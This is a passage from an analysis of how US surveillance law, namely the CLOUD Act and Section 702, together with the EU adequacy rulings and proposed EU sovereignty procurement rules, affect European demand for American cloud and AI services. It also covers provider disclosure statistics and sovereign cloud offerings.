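The European data also omit the period that matters most. Synergy's series for European providers starts in 2017, more than three years after the disclosures, so it can't show whether customers left in 2013 or 2014. For earlier years there are only worldwide figures. Synergy Research Group's *AWS Remains Dominant Despite Microsoft and Google Growth Surges* (2016) gives Amazon 31% of the world market in 2015 and Microsoft 9%, and reports that Amazon's share was still rising. But a company can gain share worldwide while losing it in Germany, particularly if its home market is growing fast.

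Castro's forecast of what the leaks would cost depends heavily on what he assumed would happen without them. On Synergy's latest figures, European providers had 29% of their home market in 2017, which left 71% for everyone else, mostly Americans. That is closer to the 75% he had expected for 2016 without the leaks than to the 55 to 65% he had expected with them, although he defined the market more broadly. But he had also assumed that the American share would shrink with or without the leaks. In Europe it grew after 2017, so his baseline is a poor guide to what the leaks cost.

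The AI boom now makes any loss of foreign customers harder to detect in company results. Fröhlich (2026), in *US-Infrastruktur boomt*, looked for signs of European distrust in the results of American storage and server makers. Dell's revenue had grown 58% in a year, helped by $16.4 billion of AI servers in a single quarter, and NetApp's had grown 30%. Most of these companies publish too little about Europe to show whether customers there are leaving. IBM, a partial exception, reported that revenue rose 4.1% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa but fell 5.5% in Germany. Those figures cover everything IBM sells, however, and one weak quarter in Germany could have many causes.

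European suppliers report a surge in interest. Le Monde Informatique writes that demand for products from Nextcloud, a German maker of file-sharing software, has grown fivefold since President Trump's second term began, and that demand for T-Systems' sovereign cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025. The companies supplied both figures, and "demand" may include enquiries that never lead to a sale. Even a fivefold increase would barely change a market of this size if it started from a small base.

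Much of the new spending may go to work that American companies were not already doing. Gartner (2026) forecast in February that European spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would rise from $6.9 billion in 2025 to $12.6 billion in 2026. Worldwide, it expected 80% of such spending to come from new projects or older systems not yet in any cloud. If Europe follows that pattern, about $10 billion of the $12.6 billion would go to work that no foreign cloud company was doing. American companies' sales could therefore keep rising while they missed out on the new business.

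### The missing causal study

Nobody seems to have published a causal estimate of how the leaks affected American technology companies' sales abroad. Forecasts, anecdotes and surveys have taken its place. According to SecurityWeek, even ITIF's 2015 report suggested that the damage was impossible to quantify.

The study closest in method, Kao and Tadepalli's *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2026), examines a different harm, the loss of secrets to rivals. It uses publicly known cases of spying on American companies between 1995 and 2024. Revenue at the companies where the spying succeeded fell by roughly 40% within five years. Companies that had fended off the spies showed no such decline, which makes it more likely that the espionage itself caused the damage. The 40% doesn't measure revenue lost because customers feared the American government.

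A similar study of the leaks could compare foreign and domestic sales before and after June 2013 at companies named in the PRISM slides and at comparable companies that were not. If foreign sales fell behind domestic sales only at the named companies, distrust would be a likely reason.

Foreign customers may have blamed every American company, as Castro came to believe. Cisco was not among the companies named in June 2013, but it still reported hesitant buyers. If unnamed companies also lost customers, comparing them with the named ones would understate the harm. Comparing American companies with European ones would avoid this problem, but it would exaggerate the gap, because some customers who left American companies would have gone to European ones. The best design would probably need contracts or invoices from individual customers, which companies rarely publish.

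### Trade after an adequacy decision

The most careful statistical evidence on data and foreign sales concerns data protection law. *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026) studies 14 EU adequacy decisions made between 2000 and 2020 and finds that digital trade between the EU and an approved country rose by 7 to 9% relative to non-digital trade.

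They used a gravity model, which gets its name from an analogy with physics. Two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart or if other barriers make trade costly. Adding a term for adequacy gives, in simplified form:

log(trade) = β × adequacy + exporter effect + importer effect + other features of the pair

The exporter and importer effects account for whatever makes a country trade a lot with everyone. The other features include distance, a shared language and trade agreements. After accounting for these, β measures the extra trade associated with an adequacy decision, and a value of 0.08 means about 8% more. Comparing digital with non-digital trade also helps to rule out better overall relations as the explanation, since those should increase sales of cars as well as software.

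The size of the effect varies between versions of the study. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023), a working paper with data to 2018, gave a range of 6 to 14%, depending on what counted as digital trade. The American agreements accounted for most of that result.

The published article finds that approved countries also traded more with one another, but only when the United States was among them. The working paper suggests this is because an American company that handles Europeans' data can pass some of the work to one in Argentina without extra safeguards if the EU has approved both countries. Without the United States, the approved countries would have little of this work to share.

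A gravity model gives an average, so the researchers used a synthetic control to study individual countries. For Argentina, they combined similar countries in proportions chosen to resemble Argentina before its adequacy decision. They estimated the decision's effect as the difference between Argentina's later digital trade and that of this combination. Argentina gained more than New Zealand. Its extra trade within the group was with the United States, while New Zealand's was with other approved countries.

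None of this measures trust, because an adequacy decision mainly changes what a company must do to move data legally. In an earlier manuscript of the article, Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2025) describe what a company must do without one. It usually needs standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission, or internal rules approved by national regulators. It may also have to hire data specialists and pay auditors, and it must draft new clauses whenever it changes how it processes the data. The burden is heaviest for small companies. An adequacy decision removes this burden even if customers trust the foreign government no more than before.

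Legal permission and trust overlap somewhat, because the EU considers the rule of law and public authorities' access to data before it approves a country. Customers may take its approval as a sign that the country is safe, and the study cannot separate the effect of that reassurance from the effect of reduced paperwork. The link is especially close for the United States, because the EU's top court struck down both earlier American arrangements due to government access to data, though judges rather than customers made those decisions.

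The estimate still gives a rough idea of how much trade might be lost if permission were withdrawn. Digital trade between the EU and the United States was $264 billion in 2020, according to the 2023 working paper. If withdrawing a decision reversed the 7 to 9% gain, the two sides would trade about $17 billion to $22 billion less a year. That calculation applies an average to a very unusual pair of trading partners, counts sales in both directions, and assumes that companies would respond as strongly to losing a decision as they did to gaining one. It may also miss many cloud sales, because trade statistics may record a hospital's purchase from an American company's Irish subsidiary as a purchase from Ireland.

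## Court cases and disclosure reports under the CLOUD Act

Until 2018 it was unclear whether American prosecutors could use a warrant to obtain data that an American company stored abroad. Microsoft challenged a warrant for the contents of one email account stored in Ireland, and the case reached the US Supreme Court.

### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's email account as part of a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails, which were stored in a data centre in Dublin. It argued that a warrant under the Stored Communications Act of 1986 had no force abroad, and that prosecutors should ask Ireland for help under the two countries' legal-assistance treaty. The government replied that Microsoft's staff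 could retrieve the emails from the United States, so no search would take place in Ireland.

Two judges in New York ruled for the government, but in July 2016 the federal appeals court there, the Second Circuit, ruled for Microsoft. American statutes normally apply only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and the court thought the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin.

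The Second Circuit's ruling was hard to apply to other companies. Google split up its customers' files and moved the pieces between data centres automatically, so an email's location could change from day to day, and prosecutors could hardly know which government to ask for it. In February 2017 a magistrate judge in Philadelphia declined to follow the ruling and ordered Google to comply with similar warrants.

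The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018. Congress passed the CLOUD Act on 23 March, before the Court ruled, and prosecutors obtained a new warrant under it. The Court dismissed the case in April because there was nothing left to decide. Microsoft, which had wanted Congress to settle the matter, had supported the bill.

Under the Act, a provider's duty to disclose data depends on whether it controls the data, regardless of where the data is stored. Keeping its records in Frankfurt may still help the hospital comply with European law.

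### The conflict with Article 48

Two months later the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply. Under its Article 48, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data has no force in the EU unless it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty. A CLOUD Act warrant is based on American law alone. A provider that receives one risks contempt of court in the United States if it refuses to comply, and a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue if it complies.

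Article 48 still allows a provider to rely on other grounds in the regulation for sending data abroad. In its brief to the Supreme Court in the Microsoft case, the European Commission mentioned important reasons of public interest as one possible ground. The EU's data protection authorities were stricter in 2019, and thought an American warrant could rarely justify a transfer unless someone's life or safety was at stake.

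The CLOUD Act lets a provider raise such conflicts by asking a judge, within 14 days, to cancel or change the order. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure could break the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A country qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with the United States under the Act. The Netherlands has none, so the hospital's provider would have to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which American judges weigh another country's interests against those of the United States.

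AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, a page for customers of Amazon's cloud business, says the Act recognises providers' right to challenge requests that conflict with foreign law. That is true, but it would give a Dutch reader too favourable an impression, because the Act's own procedure for such challenges is currently closed to EU customers.

Many of providers' objections to requests are unrelated to foreign law. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, for example, mentions requests that are unsigned, too broad or addressed to the wrong company. According to AWS, the Justice Department has also required prosecutors since May 2023 to get approval from its Office of International Affairs before seeking an order against a provider in the United States for evidence they know is abroad. This requirement could stop a warrant for the hospital's records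 before a judge sees it, but the department can change its policy at any time.

### Agreements with Britain and Australia

The Act also lets the US government sign executive agreements with countries whose legal safeguards it accepts. The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. The US government has announced negotiations with Canada and the EU.

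Before the CLOUD Act agreements, a British detective who wanted emails from Microsoft usually had to go through the US Justice Department and an American court. Now British authorities can send an order in a serious criminal case straight to the company. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft received between 500 and 999 British orders for content and fewer than 500 Australian ones.

The agreements give foreign customers limited protection. The US government may not use the British agreement to obtain a British hospital's data from a British provider. But if the hospital uses Microsoft, American prosecutors don't need the agreement, because they can serve an ordinary warrant on Microsoft in the United States. The hospital still benefits from the agreement, because it lets Microsoft use the Act's 14-day procedure. An agreement with the EU would presumably give the Dutch hospital the same advantage,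 and might also supply the international basis that Article 48 requires.

### Why two transatlantic arrangements fell

The European courts, meanwhile, were dealing with surveillance by intelligence agencies. After the Snowden disclosures, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States. Facebook relied on Safe Harbour, an arrangement the Commission had approved in 2000. It let American companies receive European data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles.

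In October 2015, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's approval of the Safe Harbor principles in Schrems I. The principles bound companies but not the US government, and national security requirements overrode them. The Court held that general access by public authorities to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. It also objected that Europeans had no legal remedy to see, correct or delete their data.

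By then President Obama had placed some limits on surveillance of foreigners. Presidential Policy Directive 28, of January 2014, required the intelligence agencies to consider people's privacy whatever their nationality. It restricted the purposes for which they could use data collected in bulk, and extended some of the limits on storing and sharing Americans' data to foreigners' data. The Commission relied partly on the directive when it approved Privacy Shield, a replacement for Safe Harbour, in 2016. Privacy Shield also included an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle European complaints.

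Schrems II ended Privacy Shield in July 2020. The Court found that the directive did not limit surveillance under Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 to what was strictly necessary, and that it gave Europeans no rights they could enforce against the US government in court. The ombudsperson belonged to the executive and could not make decisions binding on the intelligence agencies. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) summarises the grounds of both rulings as inadequate privacy and inadequate redress.

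Synergy recorded a fall in European providers' share of their home market in the years on either side of the second ruling, which suggests that the ruling did not drive many European customers away from American cloud companies. The Court had left companies another legal route, standard contract clauses, though they had to check whether the clauses gave enough protection in practice. Many customers could therefore keep their American provider and pay for more legal work.

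### The review court and the Latombe case

President Biden issued Executive Order 14086 in October 2022 to meet the Court's objections. It allows American agencies to collect signals intelligence only for listed purposes, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate, terms taken from European law. A European who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain through a national regulator. An official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates, and the complainant can then appeal to the Data Protection Review Court.

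The Data Protection Review Court is part of the executive branch, despite its name. The Attorney General appoints its judges from outside the government, and their decisions bind the intelligence agencies. A special advocate argues for the complainant, who isn't allowed to see the classified evidence. Complainants don't have to prove that anyone spied on them, but they never find out whether anyone did. The final reply states only that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a remedy, without specifying which.

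The Commission approved the resulting EU–US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the approval, arguing that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without a judge's prior permission. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It accepted that the Attorney General could remove the review court's judges only for good cause, and found that review of bulk collection by that court after the fact was enough.

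The General Court judged the approval on the facts as of July 2023, so its ruling is not much evidence of how safe the framework is now. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which helps select the review court's judges and checks how the agencies follow the order. Chavez thinks the US Supreme Court's later decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's dismissal of a federal trade commissioner, shows that safeguards are weak if the president controls the people who apply them.

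Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, asking it to set aside the judgment and annul the Commission's approval. The other parties are the Commission, Ireland and the United States (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The appeal was still pending when Chavez wrote in July 2026.

Latombe's case could fail for a reason unrelated to surveillance. EU Law Analysis (2025) explains that he sued directly, rather than through a national court, and so had to show that the decision affected him personally. An expert quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum notes that the Court of Justice must examine this kind of standing question even if nobody raises it. If Latombe lost on that point, the framework would survive without the Court approving American surveillance. Another challenger could then bring the same objections through a national court,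 as Schrems did.

Joe Jones, also quoted by the Forum, warns against predicting the result from the opinion of the Court's adviser, the advocate general, because the judges have done "a 180" on such opinions in data-transfer cases. This is slightly overstated, since the Court followed its adviser in Schrems I and struck down Safe Harbour.

### Section 702 after June 2026

Surveillance under Section 702 has continued since the law lapsed. On 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension and then left for recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Sledge (2026) reported in November, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that the surveillance court's existing orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027.

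*A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that some lawmakers worried that companies would challenge the directives in court and stop handing over data during the case, although people on all sides of the debate expected such a challenge to fail. The lapse has therefore changed nothing so far for the Dutch hospital.

Congress had not renewed the law by 20 November. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the new Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics were holding out for major reforms, including a warrant requirement.

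That reform would probably do little for European buyers. The warrant that critics have long wanted would apply when officials search the collected data for Americans' communications, so agencies could still target foreigners abroad without one. Even letting the law lapse for good might not satisfy European privacy lawyers, because agencies could try to replace some of the lost intelligence by tapping networks abroad under Executive Order 12333, which involves no yearly approval by the surveillance court.

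### How often providers hand over data

Microsoft began counting American demands for data stored abroad in its report for the first half of 2018, just after the CLOUD Act passed. From July to December 2025, the latest period covered, it received 27,412 demands from law enforcement worldwide for data from consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook.com accounts. It disclosed content, such as emails or files, in response to about 5% of the demands, and other information, such as names and internet addresses, in response to another 61%. About a fifth of the demands (5,587) came from the United States, and 115 of those were warrants for content stored outside the country.

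Far fewer requests seek organisations' data. Microsoft received 190 requests for the data of enterprise customers, which are mainly companies, public bodies and schools that buy more than 50 user licences. It disclosed content in 45 cases, 31 of them involving American law enforcement. In 96 cases it disclosed nothing, because there was no data, Microsoft rejected the request, or the authorities withdrew it or went to the customer instead.

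The figure most relevant to the hospital is smaller still. US law enforcement obtained content belonging to three non-American enterprise customers whose data was outside the United States, one of them in the EU or the four neighbouring EFTA countries. Of Microsoft's earlier summaries, *MSFT GRR Enterprise One Pager H1 2024* reports one such customer, while *MSFT GRR Enterprise One Pager H2 2024* and *MSFT GRR Enterprise One Pager H1 2025* each report five.

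| Period | Enterprise requests from all governments | Non-US customers whose content, stored abroad, went to US law enforcement | Of these, in the EU or EFTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 166 | 1 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 173 | 5 | 0 |
| January–June 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 |
| Two years | 697 | 14 | 2 |

One of the two European customers was a contractor for the US government, so it is a poor guide to the risk for a Dutch hospital.

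Amazon reports that AWS disclosed no enterprise or government content stored outside the United States to the US government between 2020, when it began reporting this statistic, and June 2025. It attributes this partly to legal safeguards and partly to technology, since many of its systems give its staff no way to read customers' data. Customers may also have rented raw computing power from Amazon and kept control of the data themselves, whereas Microsoft runs email for many organisations. Microsoft's numbers fit that explanation, because none of the disclosures in the second half of 2025 involved customers' content on Azure, its service for renting computing power.

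Google has published separate figures for enterprise customers since 2020, when Chavez (2020) announced the change in *Providing transparency into government requests for enterprise data* on the company's blog. These figures are harder to compare with the others because *Enterprise Cloud requests for customer information* counts requests and gives the percentage that led to the disclosure of "some information". That could mean a subscriber's name or a full mailbox, and the percentage doesn't show where the data was.

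### What the counts leave out

The biggest omission from these figures is intelligence collection. Microsoft and Google report national-security demands separately from their enterprise figures, and Amazon's figure of zero, which it presents as a result of the CLOUD Act, presumably omits them too. American law lets companies publish the number of such demands only in broad ranges and after a delay.

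For January to June 2025, Microsoft reported between 0 and 499 orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, affecting between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. These orders may fall under Section 702 or other parts of the act. One person can have several accounts, so the number of people affected is probably lower. By comparison, content from five foreign organisations went to American law enforcement in the same half-year. Nobody outside the government and Microsoft knows how many of the accounts affected by the intelligence orders belonged to foreign hospitals or ministries.

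Secrecy also affects criminal cases, though less. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 1,823 orders forbidding it to tell customers about a demand, covering 32% of the American demands it received. Microsoft includes these cases in its totals, but outsiders learn nothing else about them. Chavez reports that Google has challenged sealed orders for enterprise customers' data on free-speech grounds in a federal appeals court.

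The definitions also leave out some cases. A medical practice with 30 licences is too small to count as an enterprise customer at Microsoft unless it also buys Azure. The 14 customers in the table exclude foreign customers whose files are in Virginia, because that column covers only data stored abroad. They also exclude customers who had only non-content data disclosed, although records of who emailed whom, and when, could reveal a good deal about a ministry. The table counts customers, so one entry could represent one employee's mailbox or a hundred mailboxes.

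### Testimony in Paris

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, the head of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France. The senators asked whether he could guarantee, under oath, that Microsoft would never hand French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' consent. He said he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened.

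The senators learned nothing new about American law from his refusal, but few ministers read American statutes, and a Microsoft executive's answer under oath is easy to quote in a debate on procurement. His reassurance was harder to assess because, although Microsoft can count the warrants it receives, it could not have told the Senate about a directive under Section 702 even if there had been one.

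The EU's Data Act does not change American powers to demand data, but it is meant to make the risk easier for buyers to see. Since September 2025 it has required cloud providers to publish which country's law governs the infrastructure behind each service. They must also describe in general terms how they prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when that would break European law. This second duty does not cover patient records, the hospital's main concern, because they are personal data, although measures such as customer-held keys protect both kinds of data.

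### What a buyer can infer

Microsoft uses its figures to argue that fears about the Act are exaggerated. Its *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* puts disclosures of foreign enterprise content to American law enforcement at 0.008% of all the demands the company has received each year since the Act. The recent rate looks somewhat higher, at about 0.015%. Microsoft's *Enterprise Disclosures to Law Enforcement* gives an average of more than 55,000 demands a year, and eight foreign customers had content disclosed in 2025.

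A buyer such as a hospital needs to know what share of comparable customers have had data disclosed, which neither percentage measures. Most of the 55,000 demands concern private individuals, and many come from police forces outside the United States, so a rise in German fraud cases would increase the total and make the CLOUD Act look safer. The hospital in the earlier example put the yearly chance of disclosure at 0.1%. Eight disclosures a year would match that estimate if Microsoft had only 8,000 foreign enterprise customers with data abroad. It surely has many times more, so the hospital's estimate was too high, at least for warrants.

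The calculation doesn't work for the foreign ministry in the same example, which valued its secrets at €100 million. If the chance of disclosure is one in 100,000 a year, the expected loss is €1,000, which the ministry can ignore. But if intelligence agencies are interested in the ministry and the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is €1 million. The ministry can't tell from the warrant figures which estimate is closer, because the demands it fears are counted only within the range of 33,500 to 33,999 accounts, or aren't in any company's figures if an agency taps the network itself.

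A low count today also doesn't guarantee a low count in ten years, and intelligence collection has grown. According to US government figures, Section 702 had 89,138 targets in 2013, about a quarter of the number in 2025. Some of that growth must reflect more people and more accounts online. But it happened under presidents of both parties and alongside new safeguards for foreigners, so a cautious ministry has some reason to expect more of it. The hospital has much less reason to worry, unless its patients include people of interest to the US government.

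Customers' behaviour suggests that most see themselves as more like the hospital. Microsoft lets organisations hold their own encryption keys in many cases, but it reports that even its largest customers usually prefer to leave the keys with Microsoft because they worry about loss or theft. They seem to think losing a key is a more likely disaster than an American disclosure order. Customers who won't manage their own keys to prevent disclosure are unlikely to give up a better AI model to prevent it, though they might do so if they feared being cut off.

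## Purchasing rules and the products offered to satisfy them

In 2025, technology chiefs told Gartner that they expected to rely more on local providers. Government purchasing is better evidence of how much the risk matters, because a public body that chooses a safer service has to pay the extra cost.

On the invented figures used earlier, the Dutch hospital expects to lose €10,000 a year from disclosure and €20,000 from a cutoff, so it should pay at most €30,000 a year extra for an equally good service that removes both risks. The Dutch government might reasonably pay more, because a cutoff could hit at once every hospital that uses the same provider, leaving patients with nowhere else to go. But the government may also want to help Dutch companies, in which case the amount it spends would not reflect only the risk.

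### The EU's four levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill published on 3 June, would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels" and limit which ones public bodies can buy. Hosted AI models seem to fall under the bill, although the criteria describe cloud services in general. An annex sets out the requirements for each level.

| Level | Control of the provider | Staff | Software from outside the EU | Check |
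|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign owner allowed | Outside support allowed, with safeguards | Allowed | Self-assessment |
| 2 | Foreign owner allowed if it cannot reach data or disrupt service | In the EU | Allowed, with code audits and a plan to replace it | Independent audit |
| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country | EU citizens in the EU | As level 2 | Independent audit |
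| 4 | No foreign control | EU citizens in the EU | No foreign control over its development or upkeep | Independent audit |

At every level, the provider must have a legal base in the EU and keep its infrastructure there. Customer data must also stay in the EU, but a public body can waive this requirement at the first three levels, and at level 4 it covers only data judged sensitive. From level 2 upwards, the provider may not let a foreign company train AI on data that the service generates.

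One condition, which applies from level 1, is related to safety cooperation. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before they are known to have been exploited. The likely target is China, where companies must report vulnerabilities to the government within 48 hours. American pre-release testing should not break this condition while it remains voluntary. If the US government made testing compulsory and developers had to disclose unexploited flaws in their software, American providers might lose even level 1. No other condition in the criteria concerns model testing.

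### Who would have to buy what

Most public bodies would have to use services of at least level 1. Levels 2 to 4 are for activities that help preserve public order, in areas such as defence, justice, policing and border control, and in listed critical sectors, including health and energy. Each member state would decide within a year which activities qualify and which level each one needs. The Commission could overrule a choice it thought too weak.

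The Dutch hospital could therefore end up at any level, depending on how the Dutch government judged the risk. If the hospital is legally a private body, as many Dutch hospitals are, it would have no such duty at first. The Commission could later require private organisations in critical sectors to assess and reduce their risks.

An office that had to move to another service would get at most 12 months to do so. It could be exempt if no adequate service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had drawn no suitable bids, or if compliance would bring "disproportionate cost". The last exemption suggests that the Commission does not want sovereignty regardless of cost, but the article doesn't define "disproportionate". An office that likes its American provider might consider 20% extra disproportionate, while another might accept 50%.

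For innovative cloud services and AI systems, buyers would also have to award points for a bidder's contribution to European industry. These points must be "ancillary and not decisive", so they could change the outcome when bids are close but should not let a much worse European model win.

### Where American companies would be shut out

An American company's European subsidiary could probably meet level 1 of the bill's standards with little change. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) is therefore wrong about level 1 in stating that no American provider could legally meet the standards.

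Whether Amazon and Microsoft can meet level 2 is harder to judge. A provider with a foreign owner must show that it has taken measures to prevent foreign access to customer data and even the "possibility" of foreign disruption. It must also show that its owner's home country cannot make it enforce sanctions that European law does not recognise. If auditors ask whether the US government has the legal power to do these things, both companies will fail, because American statutes grant it. If auditors accept technical barriers, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds and a European unit that can operate independently, the companies might pass. Much public business could depend on which test auditors apply, since member states that want to keep their American suppliers can assign most of their sensitive work to level 2.

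Open Future's critique *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) concludes that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European alternative. Open Future is a European group that favours open-source public infrastructure.

American-owned providers could reach level 3 only if the Commission approved the United States as a whole. To be approved, a country needs an adequacy decision, which the United States has for now. It must also have no measures that could compel a provider to interrupt service or apply sanctions Europe rejects, and none that impede the supply of "state-of-the-art technologies". The emergency-powers and export-control laws seem to disqualify the United States under both of these last two conditions, even if Washington never uses them against Europe. Level 4 allows no exceptions for any country.

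Nobody has yet bought anything under these rules. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 11 November that members of the European Parliament were pressing for the bill. A week later, EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, still listed it as legislation in progress. The Parliament and the member states can both change it. After it takes effect, governments would have a year to assess their risks and up to another year to move, so its effect on sales may not show before the end of the decade.

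### France's SecNumCloud

France already has a stricter scheme. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the EU bill as an attempt to scale up ideas from SecNumCloud, a security qualification that the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services. Since 2022, qualified providers have had to be headquartered in the EU. No single non-EU shareholder may hold more than 24% of a provider, and non-EU shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. A 2024 law requires French state bodies that put especially sensitive data in a commercial cloud to choose one protected against access by non-EU governments, which in practice usually means one with SecNumCloud qualification.

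SecNumCloud most resembles level 3 of the EU bill, but the bill would have auditors examine vetoes, rights to appoint directors and influence through commercial links as well as shareholdings. A company whose whole service runs on software licensed from Google might meet the French shareholding caps and still have to argue under the bill that Google does not control it.

S3NS, which is majority-owned by the French defence group Thales, runs a cloud built on Google's technology. It obtained SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025, so French ministries can buy a European-owned service that relies largely on American technology. The EU bill would probably let them keep buying it at level 3, but level 4 would exclude S3NS because Google controls how the software develops.

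### Two migrations

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving its administration's email from Microsoft to open-source software in October 2025. The move covered more than 40,000 mailboxes and took about six months, and some staff complained of disruption. The state's digital ministry expected to spend about €9 million on the wider switch to open source in 2026 and save more than €15 million on Microsoft licences that year.

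If those figures hold, the state will have reduced its exposure to American orders and saved money as well. The migration would then be weak evidence of what a government would pay for sovereignty, because a state with no worries about Washington might have made the same choice.

Munich's experience shows that such savings can be temporary. The city moved about 15,000 computers from Windows to open-source Linux, completing the project in 2013, and estimated the savings at more than €10 million. In 2017 the council voted to go back to Windows, at an estimated cost of €50 million. Staff had complained that their software did not work well with other offices' software, although supporters of Linux blamed the city's organisation and politics. Munich had started the project a decade before the Snowden disclosures, mainly to avoid depending on one supplier.

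Both cases involved email, documents and desktop software, where open-source programs have had decades to catch up. An office that gives up the best AI model may lose more, and how much is hard to predict because the field changes so quickly. A new project has no existing system to migrate. The European Central Bank, for example, chose the French company OVHcloud as the sovereign cloud provider for its planned digital euro.

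### Counting sovereign AI projects

Governments have also started buying "sovereign AI", a label for national data centres, local-language models and much else. By one count, there were about 40 such projects in some 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. These totals are loose because there is no agreed definition of a sovereign project, and a large data centre counts the same as a small language model.

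*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on the flagship sovereignty programmes of five large American companies. As of June 2026, it found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", which are data centres designed for AI. It also found 18 initiatives under OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's programme for foreign governments. About half involved Stargate, the company's data-centre project, and six were purely educational.

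These numbers are consistent with the larger total, since they leave out projects run by local companies and some countries appear on both lists. Many of these projects buy more American technology, so the increase doesn't show that governments are abandoning it, even if they distrust Washington. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a report that sovereign AI brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

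### What the sellers offer

American companies have responded with a range of products, including sovereign versions of their clouds. Meinhardt and colleagues note that these cost more and are more complicated to run than the ordinary versions.

The simplest offer is regional storage. OpenAI lets customers in Europe and Asia store and process their data in their own region, which helps them comply with local data rules. A hospital that chose this would give up little, but regional storage would not prevent a US warrant under the CLOUD Act or a cutoff of service.

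Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud goes further by letting customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw access at any time. This protects stored files, but a model needs readable text, so with keys alone the hospital must choose between secrecy and using the model.

Confidential computing is meant to remove that choice. Before the hospital's key server releases a key, the protected hardware sends it a signed report of exactly what software is running. If the hospital has approved that software, the server releases the key, the hardware decrypts the record inside the protected area, and only an encrypted summary comes out. The operator can still switch the machine off, and the hospital still has to trust the chip's maker, usually an American company. Researchers have also broken some of these protections by tampering with the machines.

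Microsoft addressed that fear in April 2025, when it promised European governments that it would fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A lawsuit would help most if a judge paused the order while the case continued. A pause is unlikely under the export-control rules, so the promise is weakest against the kind of order that affected Anthropic in June 2026. Meinhardt and colleagues also see the promise, which Amazon has matched, as an admission that these products leave customers within reach of American law.

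The company also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if it had to stop serving Europe. This could shorten a long outage, but the partners would need engineers who understood the code and enough machines to run it. American export controls can also apply to American software abroad, so a partner with business in the United States might hesitate to use the code against the US government's wishes.

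Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, has no physical or logical connection to the company's global system. EU residents run it, and Amazon says they have their own copy of the source code they need to maintain it. This makes cutting off service slower and harder, because someone in Germany would have to do it or Amazon would have to withhold updates. Amazon still owns the cloud through German subsidiaries, so an American warrant might reach the data. The new cloud opened with about 90 services, compared with more than 200 on Amazon's ordinary cloud.

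In partner-run clouds such as S3NS and Bleu, a French joint venture that uses Microsoft's technology, a local company operates the service and controls access to the data. Google and Microsoft then have nothing to hand over, which makes this the strongest protection against a warrant among the connected clouds. Meinhardt and colleagues describe it as a jurisdictional "shield". But Thales, the majority owner of S3NS, may itself come under American jurisdiction because it does business in the United States, where it supplies electronic passport covers and biometric systems to the Department of Homeland Security. An American court would still have to find that Thales controlled its subsidiary's data, and French law would support Thales in resisting the demand.

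A partner-run cloud would also keep working at first after a cutoff. If the US government barred Google from supplying S3NS, S3NS could keep its machines running, but it would stop getting security updates and become steadily more dangerous to use.

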